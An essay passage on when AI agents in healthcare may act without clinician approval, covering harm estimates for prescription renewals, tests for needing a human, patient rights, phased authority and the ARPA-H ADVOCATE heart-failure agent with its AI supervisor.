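Many patients who could use an AI system would otherwise wait a long time for a doctor or never see one. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Bergman argues that making doctors more productive with AI can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can see. Letting agents handle a defined part of care on their own could close the gap. Someone who now waits weeks or drives for hours could have an online visit with an agent, which would hand anything serious to a human.

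This changes the calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that serious harm follows 1 in 1,000 renewals that a doctor approves, 3 in 1,000 that an AI system makes alone, and 10 in 1,000 requests that nobody handles in time. If the rules require a doctor's approval and doctors can reach a share q of patients in time, the harm per 1,000 patients is:

1 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 9q

Requiring approval is safer than AI alone only if 10 − 9q is less than 3, so q must be above about 78%. If doctors reach 90% of patients, approval leads to 1.9 serious harms per 1,000 instead of 3. If they reach only 60%, it leads to 4.6, even though doctors make the AI's decisions safer whenever they review them.

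The argument applies only to patients who would otherwise go without a renewal. If most users of an app already have a doctor who renews prescriptions promptly, q is close to 100% for them and the app adds risk. A state can also reduce the harm of waiting in other ways, such as letting an agent renew a drug for 30 days and book a review. This keeps the patient supplied and limits how long a mistake lasts.

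### Seven tests

Together, these positions suggest seven tests for whether a particular decision needs a human.

1. Severity: How much harm could a wrong decision do? Greater harm calls for stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer would prevent it.
2. Reversibility: Could someone undo the decision or treat its effects?
3. Speed of feedback: How soon would an error show? If it shows within minutes, monitoring may be enough. If it takes years, someone has to follow up patients long afterwards.
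4. Data: Does the system see what the decision needs? If not, a human helps only if she can get the missing facts, by reading another record or asking the patient.
5. Values: Could two well-informed patients with the same illness reasonably choose differently?
6. Compulsion or rationing: Does the decision override someone's wishes, or give one patient a bed or an appointment that another needs?
7. Presence: Does the patient need someone to examine, comfort or listen to them?

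Severity, reversibility, feedback and data all affect whether a human check would prevent harm, and their effect can change as software and records improve. Values and compulsion raise the question of who has the right to decide, which a more accurate system doesn't settle. When a decision calls for a person to be present, that person doesn't have to be the one who makes it.

| Task | Human role | Why |
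|---|---|---|
| Clearing a normal screening image | Neither, for images the software clears with high confidence | Misses are serious but rare, and show slowly. This needs long follow-up and a trial in which no human reads the cleared images |
| Renewing a stable drug | Neither if the system sees recent tests and symptoms, otherwise judge | Most errors are correctable, but missing data can hide a dangerous one |
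| Adjusting insulin with a pump | Neither for each dose. A clinician sets up the treatment and the patient monitors it | An overdose can kill, but each change is small and the sensor shows its effect quickly |
| Emergency triage | Both | Minutes matter, the patient's appearance carries information, and moving one person up makes others wait |
| Starting chemotherapy | Both | The harm can be severe and permanent, and patients weigh time against side effects differently |
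| Disclosing a cancer diagnosis | Be present | Tests have already settled the diagnosis, but the patient may need comfort, time and answers |
| Involuntary psychiatric admission | Both | The decision takes away someone's liberty, and that person must be able to question whoever made it |
| Withdrawing life support | Both | Death is irreversible, and the decision depends on what the patient would have wanted |

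"Neither" means no clinician needs to approve the individual case or be with the patient. Someone still has to set the limits, take escalated cases and monitor the results. In mammography, a technician is in the room anyway to take the image.

In triage, the AI's authority should depend on whether it is raising or lowering a patient's priority. A man with chest pain could die if the software moves him down the queue, whereas moving him up only makes other patients wait a little longer. A hospital could let the AI raise anyone's priority at once and have a nurse confirm the change afterwards, but require the nurse's agreement before lowering it. The nurse would have to see the patient, because a nurse who reads only the AI's summary may miss that he is grey and sweating.

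Chemotherapy shows why it helps to split a task. Software can calculate a dose from a patient's size and kidney function, and a pharmacist can verify it. Whether the patient should have chemotherapy depends on how much illness she would accept for a chance of more time. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* reserves both dosing and treatment selection for physicians, but the reason for keeping a human is much stronger for treatment selection.

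Involuntary admission would need a human even if software predicted danger well. If 20 of every 1,000 people assessed would seriously harm themselves in the next month, a tool that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 18 people who were in danger and 98 who weren't. About five in six of the people flagged would not have seriously harmed themselves. Clinicians may predict no better, but they can talk to the person, look for something less drastic than detention, and explain their reasons to a court. Mistakes are also hard to learn from, because if a detained person comes to no harm, nobody knows whether the detention was the reason.

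Predictions about whether a patient on life support will recover can be self-fulfilling. If software predicts that a patient will not recover and the hospital withdraws treatment, he dies and the prediction looks correct. A system trained on such cases could become too pessimistic without anyone noticing. Its forecast can still help a family, as long as the doctor explains this weakness and the forecast doesn't determine when treatment ends.

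### Whose values does the machine use?

In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the philosopher Rosalind McDougall warned that treatment software could bring back a kind of paternalism. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. A ranking depends on a goal, such as living as long as possible. If the software fixes and hides that goal, patients may never learn that a different goal would have put another treatment first. McDougall called for "value-flexible" AI, which would adapt its ranking to each patient's goals and help patients discuss those goals with their doctors.

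The choice of goal can change which treatment is best, even when the medical facts stay the same. Suppose treatment A would give a patient 14 months of life, 5 of them badly ill from side effects, and treatment B would give her 11 months, 1 of them badly ill. Software that maximises survival would recommend A. But if she values a month of illness at a fraction w of a good month, A is worth 9 + 5w good months to her and B is worth 10 + w. B is therefore better for her if w is below 0.25, which means she values a month of severe illness at less than about a week of good health.

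Value-flexible software could ask the patient about this before ranking the options. But few people know their own w, and many work out what they want by talking about it. The patient might care most about living to see her daughter's wedding in a year, which no fixed value for w would capture. The software should therefore show how the ranking changes with the patient's goals, instead of asking for a number and naming one best option.

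In *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions, since Watson only advised and the doctor and patient could still choose. He also thought machine learning could make treatment more personal by finding what works for similar patients.

Di Nucci is right that a ranking is not a decision, and that software could serve individual patients better than a general guideline. But knowing what works for similar patients doesn't tell a doctor what this patient wants from treatment. The distinction between ranking and deciding also protects patients only if someone questions the software's advice, and the experiments on human review suggest that doctors often don't. It gives no protection once an agent acts without approval, because the treatment then depends on the goal programmed into the agent. McDougall's concern has therefore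 become more important since 2019.

Leaving a decision with a human doesn't guarantee that the patient's values count either. Doctors have hidden preferences of their own, and relatives often guess wrong. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled studies in which relatives and other representatives predicted what treatment a patient would want. Their predictions were right 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on a person's writings and past choices to predict what she would want when she can't speak for herself.

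Such a model might predict her choice better than a distressed relative could, but this needs testing. Her old messages may also reflect values she no longer holds, and a prediction is not her consent. The prediction would be most useful as evidence for the people who know her to discuss.

The human who decides should usually be the patient, if she can speak for herself. The framework in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives her final authority over decisions that depend on her preferences and makes the physician responsible for explaining the options.

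### Can patients demand a human, or refuse one?

In *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to opt out of AI. They give three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their preferences, AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and a patient may reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and this right could cover some clinical decisions.

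Offering patients a human on request takes clinician time, but much less than reviewing everything. In the earlier illustration, reviewing everything a hospital's agent did took 100 clinician hours a day. If one patient in ten asked for a human, handling those requests would take 10. The hospital should also tell patients if its own evidence shows that the human makes more mistakes than the agent. Most people couldn't use the right to a human if it meant waiting six weeks for a renewal.

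Patients should also be able to choose care without a human involved when they are the ones taking the risk. Many already read test results online before a doctor calls, and a competent adult can reasonably prefer a quick prescription renewal by an AI to an appointment. A patient's agreement counts for less if the only alternative is no treatment or if the company hid the terms in a form, and it doesn't count at all if they are too ill to understand the choice.

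One person's agreement also can't cover a decision that affects others. A patient may accept an algorithm's judgement about his own place in the queue for an intensive care bed, but he can't accept it for the person who would have got the bed instead. But how to receive a cancer diagnosis can be entirely the patient's choice. The clinic can ask her at the time of the biopsy, and she may prefer to read the result alone at home and talk to someone the next day.

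## How might the boundary move over the next ten years?

AI systems will probably gain authority over patients' care one task at a time. For each task, clinicians would first approve every action, then review actions after they take effect, and finally see only the cases that the system escalates. A clinic can move a task back a step only if it still has people who can take over the work.

### From approval to escalation

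The planned phases of Utah's prescription pilot follow this order. Zabolotnii and colleagues would start a step earlier, with software that only watches for problems and alerts staff, and would stop at limited direct action under continued supervision. They argue that evidence should justify each step, because a model that seems good on average may still fail in the most dangerous cases.

| Arrangement | Evidence to collect first | What to monitor |
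|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A "shadow" test, in which the agent decides on live cases but its decisions have no effect | How many planted errors reviewers catch, and how many good decisions they spoil |
| Retrospective review | Serious errors are rare, and clinicians can reverse most of them in time | How long each action waits for review, and whether a correction reaches the patient |
| Escalation only | The agent hands over nearly all dangerous cases, including those with missing data | Random audits of cases it kept, and patients' later hospital admissions |

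Retrospective review protects a patient only if it happens before the harm. It therefore isn't a safe way to test whether an agent is ready for more authority over irreversible treatments such as chemotherapy.

A clinic needs the strongest evidence before it has clinicians review only the cases an agent escalates, because they will no longer see the agent's ordinary work. The clinic has to know how often the agent keeps a case it should have handed over, and it can't learn that from the escalated cases.

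In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* building similar steps into a licence. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system for a rural clinic would first have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing exams. It would then work in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a related plan in which the supervised period is called an AI "residency".

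The supervised period is a much better test than the exams, which have the same weakness as written cases. Bergman also wants every health system to measure results on its own patients, because a vendor's good figures may not hold elsewhere.

### One doctor's day

As an illustration, suppose a primary care doctor sees 18 patients a day, and her clinic's agent prepares 60 actions a day for her patients, such as renewals, replies to messages and orders for overdue tests. She needs an average of two minutes to check each action.

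Under prior approval, the doctor spends two hours checking, split between the early morning and the evening. The woman on lisinopril asks for her renewal at nine in the morning. The doctor opens the request at six that evening, sees that there is no recent potassium test, and orders one before approving the tablets. This catches the problem, but patients whose renewals were fine have also waited all day.

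Under retrospective review, the agent sends the renewals immediately and the doctor reads all 60 that evening. Patients no longer wait, but the reading still takes the doctor two hours, and will until the clinic lets her read only a sample. When she finds the missing potassium test, she has to phone the woman, who may already have collected her tablets.

Once the agent works by escalation only, it hands over six cases, and each takes the doctor ten minutes because the agent keeps the easy ones. The doctor spends another ten minutes auditing a few of the cases the agent kept, for a total of 70 minutes instead of 120. One of the six is the woman on lisinopril, who told the agent that she has been halving her tablets. The doctor calls her and learns that the tablets make her dizzy.

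That call is possible because the doctor has 50 spare minutes and knows the patient. Without changing the agent's authority, the clinic could instead give one doctor the escalated cases of five colleagues. She would then spend five hours a day on 30 difficult problems, mostly for people she has never met.

Some clinicians would also set limits for several agents at once, which hardly anyone does now. A renewal agent might continue the woman's lisinopril while a heart failure agent adds spironolactone, a drug that also raises potassium. The combination could be dangerous even if each agent stayed within its own limits. Someone has to write a rule that covers both agents, for example that no agent may add a second potassium-raising drug without booking a blood test within a week.

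In *AI* (2026), a podcast from the health policy organisation KFF, Wachter and the host discuss whether the doctor of the future will be a "clinician curator" instead of a diagnostician. The phrase fits the work of setting limits and auditing, but it leaves out the phone call.

### Taking authority back

Before a clinic gives an agent authority to act, it should decide what would make it withdraw that authority. Suppose it will tolerate one serious error in 1,000 actions and audits 400 actions a month. It could go back to requiring human approval before each action whenever a month's audit finds two or more serious errors. If the agent's error rate is still one in 1,000, chance alone would trigger this rule in about 6% of months. If an update has raised the rate to one in 100, each month's audit would have about a 91% chance of triggering it. A smaller increase would take longer to detect.

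Withdrawal also requires staff. Going back to prior approval would take the five doctors in the example about four more clinician hours a day, starting the next morning. A clinic that has cut those hours, or whose doctors have lost the skill, may keep a faulty agent running because it has no alternative. Emanuel, who expects AI to do much of this work, accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without it during power cuts and cyberattacks.

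The law can make withdrawal easier or harder. Under Bergman's plan, a licence would last only one or two years, so a company would have to keep showing that its system deserved one. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make withdrawal harder by requiring a two-thirds vote of a new state board for any rule that restricts what AI may do. On a nine-member board, four members could block a restriction that the other five supported.

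### ADVOCATE, an agent for heart failure

The most ambitious public attempt to move the boundary is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). It aims to produce the first AI agent authorised by the FDA to manage heart disease, starting with heart failure, and a second AI system to supervise that agent. ARPA-H describes a later extension to all chronic conditions.

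Heart failure is a sensible choice because the treatment is well proven but laborious. Doctors introduce four classes of drug and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure, potassium and kidney function. DAIC's *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (2026) cites registries in which about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. It also reports that 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practising cardiologist.

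A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient. The agent would then talk to the patient, read the medical record and wearable data, and change some prescriptions itself. According to ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the supervisor is meant to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve each output. It would let an action proceed, send it to a clinician or switch the agent into a safe mode. Hospitals would still require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* told applicants that "more automation is preferred".

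To reach the final phase, an agent tested against cardiologists must make appropriate decisions more than 95% of the time and serious errors less than 3% of the time. The supervisor must judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. These thresholds help decide which teams continue and are not a standard for general use.

They still show how much depends on the supervisor. Suppose 3% of the agent's actions are serious errors, and the supervisor stops 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the good actions. Out of 1,000 actions, one or two serious errors would get through, and clinicians would review about 77 stopped actions, nearly 50 of them false alarms. If each patient's treatment involved 20 actions a year, about 3% of patients would be exposed to an uncaught serious error in a given year.

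The result would be worse if the agent and the system supervising it missed the same problems. ARPA-H requires different teams, or at least technically independent work, for the two systems. But that independence can't help if neither system has access to a potassium result from another hospital.

ARPA-H announced the winning teams in September 2026, about three months later than planned. It has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, the maker of the insulin app, are building rival agents, and Stanford University is building the supervisor. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

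Atman and UpDoc both plan to use a language model for the conversation and explicit rules for the clinical action, much like the insulin software described earlier.

If the schedule holds, the teams will apply for FDA authorisation by about September 2028, and trials in health systems will run until about the end of 2029. Kaiser Permanente will run its agents in shadow mode before randomising patients. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* describes tests in five large health systems and in rural clinics. Manesh Patel, a cardiologist and the technical lead there, says AI is reshaping medicine and shows great promise, but has little proof behind it.

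These trials could supply much of the missing evidence, because they will count hospital admissions, deaths and serious side effects. But they will compare the agent with usual care, which leaves most heart failure patients undertreated, so an agent could do better simply by contacting patients more often. Even a good result wouldn't show whether a doctor's prior approval would have made the agent's decisions better or worse. To test that, a trial would have to randomise some patients to an agent that needs a clinician's approval for every action.

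Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, told Fierce Healthcare (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*) that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. In the same article, John Whyte of the AMA warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight could endanger patients.

### What forecasters and clinicians expect

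The boldest forecast, from the *JAMA* article by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the Khoslas, is that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for cognitive medical tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030" (quoted in Axios).

AI may be ready for clinical work well before it is widely used. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Emanuel himself says regulation, liability and payment must all be settled before AI spreads widely, and that none of them has been. Eric Topol objects that the case for AI outperforming doctors rests on studies outside real-world medicine. The article's defenders point to the study of 461 online visits, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the AI in that study gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the complaints were simple. Declining to answer is appropriate for an agent that can escalate,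 but at that rate about one patient in five would still need a clinician.

Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, expects narrow uses such as renewals to come first and thinks broad autonomous prescribing may be a decade away. That is one doctor's opinion, but it fits how insulin controllers and eye screening gained acceptance. His LinkedIn poll of 348 people is much weaker evidence. In it, 36% said the FDA would never allow AI to prescribe without human intervention, and 34% expected it within two to five years. The respondents were self-selected followers of a writer on medical technology, and the question left out the states, which decide who may prescribe.

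Clinicians disagree more about what doctors will be for than about whether AI can diagnose. Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, which he once thought would remain a human task, but he thinks patients will keep valuing the other things doctors do. In Kolata's New York Times article *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, who co-founded two AI start-ups, says AI is already outpacing doctors at diagnosis. Dr Chen, who has not worked with AI companies, says he and his colleagues have to ask when they should "just get out of the way".

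The 2030 date looks plausible for renewing stable prescriptions and for adjusting doses under explicit rules, at least in some health systems. It looks too early for decisions that depend on an examination or on what a patient values.

### Three paths to the mid-2030s

If the ADVOCATE trials reduce hospital admissions and the FDA authorises an agent around 2030, agents could gradually gain more authority. Payment would probably determine how quickly this happens. The medical reference service epocrates points out that US reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician. Early signs of this path would be a Medicare payment for such care, malpractice insurers quoting prices to cover autonomous prescription renewals, and hospitals publishing how often their agents fail to escalate. By 2035, agents might manage most routine drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure,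 with clinicians handling exceptions and audits.

Clinician shortages could instead lead to AI gaining authority before the evidence supports it. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for US states, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider and arrange state-funded payment for it. If several states passed bills like this, companies could expand before anyone had followed their patients for long. Signs of this path would include provisional licences becoming routine, escalation rates falling without a new study to justify the change, and clinics closing the posts they would need to take work back from AI. Some patients who now go without care would benefit, but AI without a doctor could become what Wachter, quoted by Khosla Ventures, calls medicine's "economy class".

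A serious incident could reverse either path. For example, an update might make an agent ignore kidney results for a weekend, and dozens of patients might be hospitalized before anyone noticed the connection. Emanuel concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A court could have a similar effect by holding a hospital liable for every unreviewed action. Insurers would then exclude autonomous actions from their policies, and more states would copy California's restrictions. Hospitals might respond by requiring a doctor's signature again without giving doctors the two minutes it takes to read each case, which would return them to the kind of review former Cigna employees described.

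The boundary could move differently for different tasks and in different states. A large health system with complete records might give AI more authority carefully while an app maker in a neighbouring state does so quickly, and an accident with the app could set back both.

### Judgement first, or presence?

Clinics may hand decisions over to AI sooner than work that needs a person in the room, because the same software can make decisions in every clinic at once and testers can count its mistakes. Someone still has to examine a swollen abdomen, insert a catheter or sit with a frightened patient.

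That person need not be a specialist. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, guesses that oncologists spend 5% of their week on long conversations about the end of life. He imagines that supporters of autonomous AI would prefer AI plus a local oncology nurse, chosen for her bedside manner, who visits patients at home. This would cost less than a specialist's time and might give patients more company, but it depends on the clinic hiring the nurse.

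Software could also take over conversations with patients before it takes over clinical decisions, as it already has in some places. Hippocratic AI's agents talk with patients after surgery but may not diagnose or prescribe. A clinic could also comply with California's new law by having a doctor approve decisions in a back office while software handles all conversations with patients. A serious incident would reinforce this pattern if lawmakers responded by requiring doctors to sign off on more decisions.

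Robots could further reduce the time staff spend with patients. If a robot drew blood or helped patients wash, a hospital would be sending staff only to talk, and those visits would be easy to cut. Lawmakers who want patients to keep human company would therefore need to regulate staffing as well as who approves decisions.
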